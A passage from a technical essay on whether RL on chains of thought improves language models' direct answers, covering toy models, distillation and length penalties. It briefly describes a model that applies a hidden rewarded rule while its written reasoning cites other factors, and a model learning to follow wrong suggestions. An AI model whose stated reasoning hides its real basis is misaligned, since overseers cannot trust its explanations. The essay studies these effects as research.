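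The same is true of atrophy, because losing a skill requires no information about correct answers. The argument covers only policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of RL could extract more information from each attempt, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

### A toy model with shared and separate parts

A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show why rising scores on written reasoning reveal so little about direct answers. Let s stand for skill that both modes use, such as multiplication. Let c stand for whatever helps only when the model writes a chain, such as checking a step, and d for whatever matters only in direct answers, such as holding 161 in one layer while a later one subtracts. The logit for a correct answer is

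*with a chain: s + c*

*directly: s + d*

and a logit x corresponds to an accuracy of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, s and c are 0 and d is −2, so accuracy is 0.50 with a chain and 0.12 without one.

RL on chains changes s and c by the same amount, because the chain logit depends equally on both. Suppose it raises each by 1. The chain logit becomes 2, for an accuracy of 0.88. The direct logit rises to −1, for an accuracy of 0.27, even though the model never practiced answering directly.

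Other changes would produce exactly the same accuracy with a chain.

| Change during training | Accuracy with a chain | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| s + 1, c + 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| c + 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| s + 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| s + 1, c + 1, d + 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| s + 1, c + 1, d − 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

In the last row, direct accuracy falls by a third even though the shared skill has improved. Neither the reward nor a drift penalty computed on chains would reflect this fall, because both depend only on s + c. The table also shows that testing direct answers isn't enough to identify the mechanism. An accuracy of 0.50 could come from a large improvement in shared skill (sharpening) or from a smaller improvement combined with a rise in d (amortisation).

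By the inner-product formula, d could fall if the inner product were negative. In terms of s and c, the gradient of the chain's log-probability at the start is 0.50 × (1, 1), and ∇D is 0.88 × (1, 0). Their inner product is 0.44, so the first step helps direct answers. If d is an entirely separate number, updates on chains don't change it, so they can't make direct answers worse.

For d to fall, some weight has to both help chains and hurt direct answers. Suppose raising c by 1 also lowers d by 1.5. The gradient of D becomes 0.88 × (1, −1.5), and the inner product becomes 0.44 × (1 − 1.5), or −0.22. Every step that improves the chains now makes the direct answer worse, and when s and c have each risen by 1, direct accuracy has fallen to the 0.08 in the last row. In a real network, this could happen if layers that had been holding 161 for a direct answer came to be used for something else during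 written reasoning.

### Measuring pressure on an unrewarded trait

Nobody can read s, c and d directly from a real model, but researchers can try to measure the pressure that training puts on a trait, including one that earns no reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced a formal framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want to know why some traits become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible, and they checked the framework on several RL pipelines.

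Much of the debate about direct answers rests on qualitative arguments, such as the claim that a skill must fade if the model never practises it. Measuring the pressures on direct answers would give the two sides something they could both test. It would also help explain a flat before-and-after score, which could result from no pressure at all or from two strong pressures that cancel.

To apply this to direct answering, one has to separate how often a model chooses to answer immediately from how often it is right when forced to. The first is an ordinary property of sampled outputs, and selection acts on it directly. Under GRPO, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-weight that a behaviour gains from a batch is proportional to

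*share of outputs that show it × their mean advantage*

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) created a case where this is easy to calculate. They trained small transformers to say whether a string of 50 symbols contained an odd or even number of minus signs. A quarter of the training texts worked through the string step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. After this first stage, the models wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and were right when they did, but their immediate answers were no better than guessing.

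Overall accuracy was therefore 62.5%. In a large GRPO group, each worked solution would have an advantage of about +0.77, and immediate answers would average −0.26. RL made the long replies dominant within a few updates, and accuracy reached 100%. The models now answered immediately less often, but this does not show how well they could do it. A tester who looked only at the probability of an immediate correct reply to the plain question could mistake this change for lost skill.

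The second trait, being right when forced, has a share of zero in ordinary reasoning RL, so any pressure on it has to come through shared weights. Soubki and colleagues offer a way to track such a trait from one checkpoint to the next, using an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology:

*ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]*

Here s is the trait score of a reply (not the s in the toy model), T is the average of s, and ω is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance term, called selection, is positive when replies with more of the trait become more likely. The other term, called transmission, is the average change in each reply's score, weighted by ω.

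For forced answers, let s be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Whether a reply is right doesn't depend on which checkpoint produced it, so the transmission term is zero. If accuracy rises from 0.12 to 0.27, as in the toy model, ω is about 2.26 for the right answer and averages 0.83 over the wrong ones. The covariance is 0.15, which must equal the rise in accuracy because the equation is true of any update. The calculation therefore confirms that direct answers improved but doesn't show which chains or tokens were responsible. The inner product is more useful for that.

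Soubki and colleagues also showed that rewarding only correctness can have a large effect on a trait the reward doesn't measure. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, and estimates from the equation closely matched the change. However, the model could follow suggestions in its training samples, so selection could act on that behavior there, which it cannot do with a forced answer.

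The transmission term would matter for a trait inside the network, such as whether the middle layers represent 161 before the model has written anything. Amortisation would look like a rise in this trait's score between two checkpoints while the question and the answer stayed the same. In their tests of internal traits, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. That made the equation easier to check, but it also prevented the measured layer from learning to compute anything new.

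## Shared circuits sharpened by training

Sharpening requires less change to the network than the other ways reasoning RL could improve direct answers, because the network only has to get better at small computations it already uses both with and without written reasoning. In the toy model, this would increase s.

### A written step is a small direct answer

When a model writes "23 × 7 = 161" in its reasoning, it in effect computes the 161 in a single pass, because it writes no working between the equals sign and the number. Answering "What is 23 × 7?" immediately is almost the same task. The model has to multiply the same numbers with the same number of layers, and only the surrounding text differs. If RL makes the model multiply more reliably in its written reasoning, its direct answer to this question should usually improve too.

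Questions that need two steps should improve less than questions that need one. Suppose a model multiplies correctly 75% of the time. When it has to answer 23 × 7 − 48 immediately, it carries a correct product through the subtraction 20% of the time. If it can't reach the answer another way, its direct accuracy is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. Training that raises multiplication accuracy to 95% lifts this only to 19%, while direct accuracy on 23 × 7 alone rises by 20 points. A test for sharpening should therefore include one-step questions, preferably using steps the model practised in its chains.

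A model's written reasoning can also improve without the model getting better at any single step. The model may learn to write "140 + 21 = 161" where it used to multiply in one go, so that each forward pass handles a smaller step. It may also learn to check a product or to start again after a mistake. The results on high-entropy tokens suggest that much of the gain from RL comes from better choices like these, which don't help when the model has to answer without written reasoning.

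*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a chain of thought as a process that switches between a limited number of internal states, which it recovers from the network's activations. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the versions fine-tuned for reasoning switched between states in more clearly differentiated patterns than their base models did. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their results on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises how reasoning unfolds over time. This kind of improvement probably wouldn't extend to immediate answers, which have no such sequence to reorganise. But the same training could also have made individual reasoning steps more reliable.

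### Which weights change

If the sharpening account is right, RL should mostly adjust circuits that pretraining built, and the weights provide some evidence of this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after RL and counted the weights that differed. RL had changed between 4% and 31.5% of them, depending on the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it had changed 14% after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples, had changed 85% to 94%.

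For two of the training methods, the researchers then repeated the run from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Each repeat produced almost exactly the same model as the original run. In one case, the repeat scored slightly higher than the original on 500 MATH problems (72.2% against 69.8%). Runs with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

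This fits with RL tuning existing circuits, but the 14% of weights that changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still about 94 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread almost evenly across the layers and weight matrices, except for the small layers that rescale activations. RL therefore likely changed some of the weights that matter for direct answers.

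Some of the "unchanged" weights may have changed slightly. The checkpoints store numbers in a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can hide a smaller change. The count also treated two values as equal if they differed by 0.00001 or less.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights may be why RL preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. If direct answering is one of those abilities, this would support the no-effect hypothesis as much as the sharpening hypothesis. We can't distinguish the two hypotheses by counting the changed weights, because by the inner-product formula the effect depends on how sensitive the direct answer is to those weights.

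*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) supports a related claim, that training for reasoning reuses internal representations the base model already had. Sharpening needs something like this, because a circuit built from scratch for written reasoning might never be active in a direct answer. But repurposing a representation could also make direct answers worse if they relied on its old use.

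### Better access to stored facts

Factual recall is a good place to look for sharpening, because a model can retrieve many facts in one step. For example, it can name Canberra as Australia's capital without working out an intermediate result.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, argue that RL makes stored facts easier to reach and adds few new ones. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions about obscure facts that it had got wrong. They then tested it on 208 questions that it had also got wrong in three attempts, though the facts were common in a large collection of pretraining text. The two sets covered different kinds of fact, such as directors and authors in training and composers and capital cities in testing.

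After RL, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%). After supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions, it answered 2 correctly (0.96%). Zhang and colleagues had selected test questions the model originally failed, so its starting score was zero, and almost any change to the weights would have produced a few correct answers. The supervised fine-tuning result suggests that this selection explains only a small part of the gain from RL.

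They also tested which part of RL was responsible. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers brought it to 2.4% when they collected the answers once at the start, and to 9.6% when they collected fresh answers for every batch. The second result is statistically indistinguishable from full RL, so most of the benefit came from repeatedly training the model on its current correct answers, and penalising wrong answers added little.

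It is less clear that the model learned to recall facts in a single pass. Its responses in training could run to 10,000 tokens, and a response earned the full reward if an acceptable answer appeared anywhere in it. The model could instead have improved by writing more before it answered, or by giving several possible answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared released reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using a prompt that asks for only the final answer. On a test of medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3 54.1%. But the reasoning models still generated reasoning before the short answer, so these scores compare answering with reasoning to answering without it.

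Another test from the same study counts slightly against sharpening. Each question gave two patent codes and asked for the nearest category that contains both, and a score measured how accurately the model recalled the path up from each code. When the two paths had two links in total, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.725. R1 was ahead at four links and led by 0.107 at six. If its training had mainly made each link easier to recall, R1 should have led on the short paths too. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 questions at each length and the models differ in more than their RL.

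There is some evidence in the other direction from models' activations. Zhang and colleagues gave versions of Qwen2.5-32B the same medical facts as questions and as complete statements, and compared the activations at the last token with those of the base model. In every version with further training, the activations had shifted more for questions than for statements. A direct answer starts from the activations at the end of the question, so a shift there could affect it before the model writes anything. The version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses shifted most, with an average similarity to the base model of 0.808 for questions and 0.892 for statements, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. The reasoning and instruction-tuned versions stayed much closer to the base model, and the instruction-tuned one averaged 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. The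 instruction-tuned version isn't a reasoning model, so the pattern isn't specific to reasoning RL.

### Rewarding the direct answer itself

*Beyond Reasoning* used GRPO to train three models to answer trivia and other factual questions without a chain of thought. The prompt told the models to answer without reasoning, and they received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A larger model judged correctness by meaning, so a correct answer could earn the reward even if its phrasing was unusual. The study removed any test question about the same fact as a training question. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

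| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The relative gain averaged about 27% over the twelve pairs. It was close to zero on SimpleQA, where the models almost never produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

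Most of the gain came from facts that the models could already produce some of the time, and that training turned into their most probable answers. *Beyond Reasoning* sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions where a model's most probable answer was wrong but 9 to 16 of the samples were right, training fixed about 52%. Of those with no correct samples, it fixed 6% to 13%. With 256 attempts at each question, the untrained models found nearly as many of the answers as the trained ones.

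The most useful training questions were those the model had not answered correctly in any of the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone recovered about 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model usually got right. Over many attempts, the model did answer some of these questions correctly, and GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large advantage.

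This experiment is a positive control, meaning it should show the effect if the effect is possible at all. It shows that RL can substantially improve single-pass recall even when each attempt provides only one bit of feedback. So if a model's direct recall stays the same after reasoning RL, the explanation can't be that one-bit rewards are unable to improve it.

But *Beyond Reasoning* trained the model to answer directly. The model sampled an immediate answer, and the update changed *P(answer | question)*, which is what the test measured. Reasoning RL never trains on immediate answers, so the 27% gain from direct training doesn't show how much a model would gain from training with written reasoning.

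In their trivia experiment, Ma and Hewitt used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts through written reasoning, and some of their examples look a lot like sharpening. One question was which writer's early stories appeared as *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before RL, the model's chain included Rabindranath Tagore as a candidate, and its final answer was "Abdul Hamid". After RL, its whole chain was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." This is very close to answering directly. In many of the cases that RL fixed, the correct answer appeared earlier in the chain, with no sign of deeper reasoning before it.

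These are selected examples, though, and the model samples its chains at random, so it might have found Kipling on another attempt before RL. The average chain also grew slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, so the model wasn't generally moving towards immediate answers.

The scores don't settle the matter either, because neither study tests transfer between direct answers and answers that follow a chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* trained and tested only the first kind, and Ma and Hewitt only the second. Ma and Hewitt did measure 45.2% on TriviaQA with an empty reasoning block before RL, but after RL they measured only the score with reasoning. Running the trained GPT-OSS checkpoint with an empty block would have tested transfer. If RL sharpens shared circuits, that score should be clearly above 45.2%.

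He and colleagues measured transfer in mathematics with a forced-answer test on Qwen3-8B. They found a small fall, whereas sharpening should produce a rise. The fall could be due to chance, however, and competition problems usually take more than one step.

### When the chain is decoration

The argument so far depends on the assumption that written reasoning helps the model reach its answer. When it doesn't, reasoning RL can train something very close to a direct answer.

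Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on its chains of reasoning. They cut each chain off after every token, forced an answer, and measured the difference between the probability of the model's eventual answer at that cut and its probability after the full chain. The chain's causal importance is the average difference over all the cuts. They also measured sufficiency, which is whether a second model, GPT-4o mini, reached the same answer from the chain alone as it did from the chain and the question together.

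RL reduced causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a value below 0.1. Accuracy could still rise on such tasks. One task required applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers. The model improved at it while its chains turned into vague plans that listed the operations but left out the intermediate grids.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same starting model without chains, using a prompt in which the answer begins right after the question. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the model trained with chains scored 0.053 lower than the one trained without them, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other tasks, it scored 0.18 higher. So where the chains had little causal role, the model did no worse when trained to answer directly.

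The runs without chains are direct practice, as in *Beyond Reasoning*. The runs with chains are better evidence about transfer. If accuracy has risen and the answer hardly depends on the chain, the model must have become better at answering with little or no working. How little working it needs is uncertain, because causal importance is an average over the whole chain. Suppose the eventual answer has a probability of 0.2 during the first quarter of the chain and 0.9 after that. With base-2 logarithms, the difference is about 0.4 at each of the early cuts and zero at the later ones, so the average is 0.1. A chain can score this low even when its first quarter is essential. Forcing an answer at the start of the chain would measure single-pass skill better than the average does.

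There is a good reason to expect RL to improve direct answers in these cases. Suppose the model answers the running example by writing "First I multiply, then I subtract" and then gives 113 with a probability of 0.12. In a large group where 12% of attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.7. The push on the logit for 113 is then 2.7 × (1 − 0.12), or about 2.4. After "161, then", where the model was almost certain of the answer, it was about 0.006, which is roughly 400 times smaller. The vague chain contains no intermediate result, so the network has to work out 113 from the question, much as it would in a direct answer. Training raises

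*P(113 | question, "First I multiply, then I subtract")*

and this probability probably depends on many of the same weights as *P(113 | question)*.

The useless chain may then survive because nothing selects against it. This is called "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with organs that have lost their function. Imagine a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded, without being told, for approving Canadians. Early in training, it approves some Canadians by chance after writing about their income. RL then makes both the approvals and the remarks about income more likely, because both came before a reward. Once the model can apply the rule in a single pass, a chain that mentions nationality earns no more than one that discusses income, so RL doesn't favor mentioning nationality. A model trained on a task of this kind made mostly the same decisions when forced to answer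 immediately, with a small loss of accuracy.

That result shows transfer from training with chains to direct answers, but the rule can be checked with one look at the application. The puzzles in Yu and colleagues' study are harder, and the weakness of the original chains seems to matter a great deal for them. If a task's chains had low causal importance at the start, it tended to stay low. Before RL on eight such tasks, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 solutions, the model relied more on its chains, and their causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of RL, compared with about 0.05 without the solutions. Accuracy also finished higher, at roughly 0.5 or above instead of about 0.3.

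Mukherjee and colleagues note that most released models go through supervised fine-tuning before RL. These models' chains are therefore probably more useful from the start than those of a small model that has not been trained to reason. The final answer token would then usually receive little gradient, so any improvement in direct answers would have to come from steps inside the chain. Decorative chains are more likely on easy questions, but a model already answers those well directly and succeeds too often to learn much from RL.

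### How much ability a direct prompt leaves unused

RL would have more to sharpen if models could already do much more in a single pass than their direct answers show. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) suggests that they can. Changing one internal state of Llama 3.1 8B before it answered raised its average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it used a full chain of thought. The same method raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with a chain of thought.

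The state is the list of numbers that the network passes from one layer to the next at a given token. Mehrafarin and Konstas first let the model write a chain of reasoning for a question and saved its state at every token. They then ran the question again with a prompt for an immediate answer, replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved states, and let the model continue. They did this for every saved state and labelled each by whether the resulting answer was correct. To build a direction for that question, they took the average of the states that led to correct answers and subtracted half the average of those that led to wrong ones. They then ran the direct prompt again and rotated its last state to point in that direction.

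The procedure therefore uses the correct answer. A chain from Llama provides about 185 states per question, and on average 17% of them lead to the right answer. On a true-or-false task the share is 47%, about what random guessing would give. With that many attempts, some state will nearly always produce the right answer, and the procedure then averages only the states that did. This also helps explain how the method could fix 64% of the questions that Llama got wrong both directly and with a chain.

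The results for the failed states suggest that the directions encode the answer more than the ability to find it. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the state towards the average of the failed states, accuracy on the true-or-false task fell to 7%. A model that had only lost that ability would score about 50% by guessing. To score 7%, it must have picked the wrong answer nearly every time or given replies that the scoring program couldn't parse. If the failed direction points to the wrong answer, the successful one probably points to the right answer.

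The model may also have already computed the answer in its written chain. After it has written "161", its states can contain that product, and a direction built from those states would transfer it to the direct prompt. The rotation takes place at layer 29 of 32 in Llama, which leaves very little of the first pass to compute anything else.

If the directions captured a general skill, averaging them over many questions should also produce a direction that helps. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried this with one direction per task. Llama's average accuracy stayed at 46%, and Qwen's fell from 52% to 50%, even though the questions used to compute each shared direction included the test questions. They also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, which didn't help either. Only the two tasks with multi-step calculations gained more than 10 points from a shared direction,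 probably because it led the models to write out some working.

The remaining problem with the headline figure is that Llama still wrote out some reasoning. After the full rotation, it wrote 19 tokens per question on average, and 39 on school word problems, where its accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. One of those replies included "$21 + $50 = $71", which is a short chain of thought. The study also rotated the state only part of the way, which gives a better idea of what happened in a single pass.

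| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 |
| Rotated a quarter of the way | 54% | 1 |
| Rotated halfway | 71% | 5 |
| Rotated three quarters of the way | 85% | 16 |
| Fully rotated | 85% | 19 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 |

When the models wrote only about one token, the gain was 8 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen, and these smaller gains still depended on knowing the right answer in advance. Both models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't measure what reasoning RL does with any unused ability. Running it on checkpoints from before and after RL could measure that, with directions built from other questions and replies limited to the answer.

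## Practised steps compressed into immediate answers

Sharpening would make each step more reliable, while amortisation would fit more steps into one forward pass, so that the model no longer had to write "161" on the way to 113. The name comes from the idea of doing a slow computation during training so that later answers need little computation.

The two mechanisms would produce different gains. In the earlier example, more reliable multiplication raised direct accuracy only from 15% to 19%, because the model still followed a correct product with a correct subtraction only 20% of the time. If training instead raised that rate to 80%, direct accuracy would reach 60%, while accuracy on 23 × 7 alone would stay at 75%.

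The boundary between sharpening and amortisation is blurred, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time already has some circuit that joins the two steps, and strengthening that circuit would count as sharpening. The clearest case of amortisation is a question that the model could never answer directly before training but can answer directly afterwards.

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, RL teaches the model to answer immediately by gradually shortening its written reasoning. The model first writes "23 × 7 = 161, and 161 − 48 = 113", later "161, then 113", and finally just "113". It drops each step once it can do that step internally. This requires a reward that favours shorter reasoning and a network that can learn to do the combined steps internally.

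### AlphaGo Zero and the missing loss

Amortisation has worked very well in the game of Go. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described their program AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its network takes in a board position and gives a probability for every move in one pass. To play at full strength, the program uses the network inside a search that explores many possible continuations and produces better probabilities. Training then pulls the network's own probabilities towards the result of the search, by minimising

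*−Σ q(move) log p(move | position)*

where q comes from the search and p from a single pass of the network.

AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played its preferred move without search. Elo measures playing strength, and by its standard formula a gap of 2,130 points means that the weaker side would win about one game in 200,000. Still, the network alone was nearly as strong as the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. That version was rated 3,144 and did use search. AlphaGo Zero's search starts from the network's own suggestions and gets stronger as they improve, so the gap doesn't show that the network had stopped learning.

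The loss trains the network in exactly the situation in which it later plays alone, with a position as input and a move as output. The counterpart for a language model would be to minimise

*−log P(113 | question)*

with the 113 taken from the end of a successful chain. Ordinary reasoning RL has no such term. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a network can absorb much of its own slow reasoning when a loss trains it to, which is weaker than showing that this happens by itself.

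Some chains open with a guess, such as "113? Let me check," which is close to a direct answer. RL could reinforce good guesses. But if the check catches the bad ones, the chain is rewarded whether or not the guess was right, so the guess gets little of the credit.

### Methods that add the loss

Researchers have trained language models to do without their written steps, and these experiments show what compression can achieve when it is the explicit aim. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with models that they had trained to write out every step. They then fine-tuned each model on the same problems while deleting more and more tokens from the beginning of the chain, until only the question and answer remained. With s tokens deleted, the loss is

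*−log P(remaining steps, answer | question)*

so at each stage the network has to absorb only a little more of the work.

For each task, the table compares a model trained only on questions and answers, a model trained while its written steps were gradually deleted, and a model that still wrote its steps.

| Task and model | Direct, never saw steps | Direct, after deletion | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
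| 5-digit × 5-digit, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit × 9-digit, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The models in the first column had also practised answering directly, so the improvement in the second column must come from learning the steps. This is good evidence that a network can learn to carry out written steps within its layers.

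The multiplication scores overstate what the model can do in one pass, because it writes the 19-token answer to a 9-digit problem from the lowest digit upwards, and each pass can use the digits already written. GSM8K answers are typically two tokens long, and on that test deleting the steps closed 67% of the gap between direct training and written steps for GPT-2 Medium, 43% for Mistral and only 7% for Phi-3. The written steps for GSM8K were also only about 20 tokens long, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands.

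On 7-digit multiplication, deleting 16 tokens of the chain per pass through the training data worked less well than deleting 8. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small never learned to answer without any written steps, but a version that kept part of its chain exceeded 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as one that wrote the full chain.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the steps all at once. They had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters answer questions by slower methods, kept the answers on which repeated samples agreed, and fine-tuned the same model to give those answers immediately. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the model's accuracy when answering immediately rose from 30% to 98%, while the slow method, which restates the question before answering it, had scored 44.5%. Because the fine-tuned model did so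 much better than the slow method, it probably learned the task from the filtered answers as well as compressing the slow method's steps.

The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reported that the same procedure failed for ordinary chains of thought. On GSM8K, the model scored about 7% when answering directly, both before and after the training, but over 50% when it wrote out a chain of thought. Deng and colleagues improved direct answers on that test by gradually deleting the reasoning steps during training, using 378,000 problems. They also used a different model, so it isn't clear whether the method, the data or the model explains the improvement.

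### What later methods changed

More recent work mostly changes where the slow answers come from. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025) and similar projects, the teacher is a full reasoning model. *NaturalThoughts* compares training a student on the teacher's whole response, on its final answer alone, and on mixtures in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples keep their reasoning. Another mixture keeps the reasoning only for questions that seem difficult. The final answer is a condensed reply that can be many words long, so it may still contain some working.

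*OneSearch-V2* (2026) applies self-distillation to a search system. The teacher's input includes keywords that come from reasoning about the user's query, and the student's input omits them. The student did better on every metric than a baseline model that was trained with the keywords and still received them when tested. *OneSearch-V2* concludes that the reasoning is now in the weights. However, the baseline was trained without self-distillation, which can improve a model in other ways, and a few keywords are much easier to train into the weights than a long derivation.

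The method most similar to AlphaGo Zero is *SelfDR* (2026), which recommends items to users. It first uses RL to train a model to write explanations, rewarding it for the quality of the resulting recommendations. It then uses a separate loss to train a student model with the same architecture to match those recommendations without writing an explanation. Adding a stage like this second one to the training of a general reasoning model could greatly improve its direct answers, but the improvement would not come from RL alone.

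Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, report a result that bears more directly on ordinary reasoning models. They say such models can "implicitly self-distill their own reasoning" and solve hard problems with almost as little computation as models that answer quickly, whereas ordinary language models collapse when they have to rely on their own reasoning. Amortisation would look like this from the outside. But an answer that takes little computation can still contain written working, as the NoThinking experiments showed, so the claim doesn't establish that the models answer in a single pass.

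### Rewards that shorten chains

Without a separate distillation stage, the pressure to compress has to come from the reward. The usual way to create it is a length penalty:

*reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × length ÷ maximum length*

A shorter reply then does better on average when the loss in accuracy is smaller than the reduction in penalty. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the model has three ways to answer the running example.

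| Reply | Tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calculations in full | 12 | 90% | 0.50 |
| "161, then 113" | 4 | 88% | 0.75 |
| "113" | 1 | 12% | 0.09 |

Training would quickly favour the middle reply and then stop there. The bare answer would need an accuracy of about 78% to overtake it.

Even so, with the length penalty a correct bare answer earns 0.97, more than any other reply, and when one is sampled, the update directly raises *P(113 | question)*. Length-penalised RL can therefore supply the term that ordinary reasoning RL lacks, though it may do so very slowly. If one reply in 200 is a bare answer and 12% of those are right, the model gets a useful example about once in 1,700 attempts.

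A token budget, which gives no reward to a reply that runs past a limit, is a cruder pressure. If the limit is 700 tokens, it treats chains of 600 tokens and one token the same, so it would encourage a model to drop its last few steps only if the limit kept falling.

Some developers instead let the model choose whether to think about each question, and give extra reward for a correct answer without thinking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.2. If the model is right 95% of the time with thinking and 80% without, its average reward is 0.95 with thinking and 0.96 without. The model therefore often practises answering directly, provided that it can't move its working into the reply.

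In its original form, GRPO also affects reply length, because it divides each output's contribution by the output's length. Training therefore reinforces each token of a correct 10-token reply ten times as strongly as each token of a correct 100-token reply, which favours brevity. But it also discourages each token of a wrong 10-token reply ten times as strongly as each token of a wrong 100-token reply, so it works against quick answers on questions where they usually fail.

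If the reward doesn't depend on length, a model can keep writing a chain of reasoning after it has stopped needing it, which is called vestigial reasoning. So chains that stay long don't rule out amortisation, which could then be detected only by making the model answer without writing the chain first.

### When long answers succeed and short ones fail

A reward for correctness alone can instead make a model's answers longer. This happens in the parity experiment described earlier, with its strings of 50 plus and minus signs, because only long, worked answers beat guessing. Tsilivis and colleagues calculate how fast the shift happens under a simple form of RL that retrains the model on its own correct replies.

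Let p be the share of replies that are long. All of these are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so the share of long replies among the correct ones is

*p′ = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ 2) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)*

The share starts at 25% and rises to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds. Once it passes a third, a model that always picks its most probable next token works through the string every time, and its accuracy jumps from chance to 100%.

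More generally, if long replies are right with probability b and short ones with probability a, each round multiplies the ratio of long to short replies by b ÷ a. In the running example, where these probabilities are 90% and 12%, the factor is 7.5. Ordinary reasoning RL therefore reduces practice at direct answers fastest on the questions where they are least accurate, which are also the questions where amortisation would help most.

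A shallow transformer can compute parity for a string of any length, so the network's depth did not limit the short answers. Some of the models eventually learned during pretraining to answer immediately for strings of only 11 or 12 symbols, but learning to do so for 50 symbols would take far too many examples.

The comparison is even clearer for multiplication. Tsilivis and colleagues generated their data with Deng and colleagues' code and trained a GPT-2 model of the same size, including written steps in a quarter of the training examples. When they switched to RL on 5-digit problems, accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% because the model began to write out its steps. Gradual deletion had taught a model of this size to solve 95% of these problems with no written steps. A network this size can therefore learn to multiply without writing out the steps, but rewarding correct answers led it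 to write more instead.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a length penalty (λ = 0.4) on strings of 15 symbols, starting RL either early or late in pretraining. They added a third type of training text, containing only every second intermediate result. A model that learns this format has to merge two steps into one pass. The next table gives the average rewards this penalty would produce if the model were always right in a format it has learned and right half the time in one it hasn't.

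| Reply | Tokens | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
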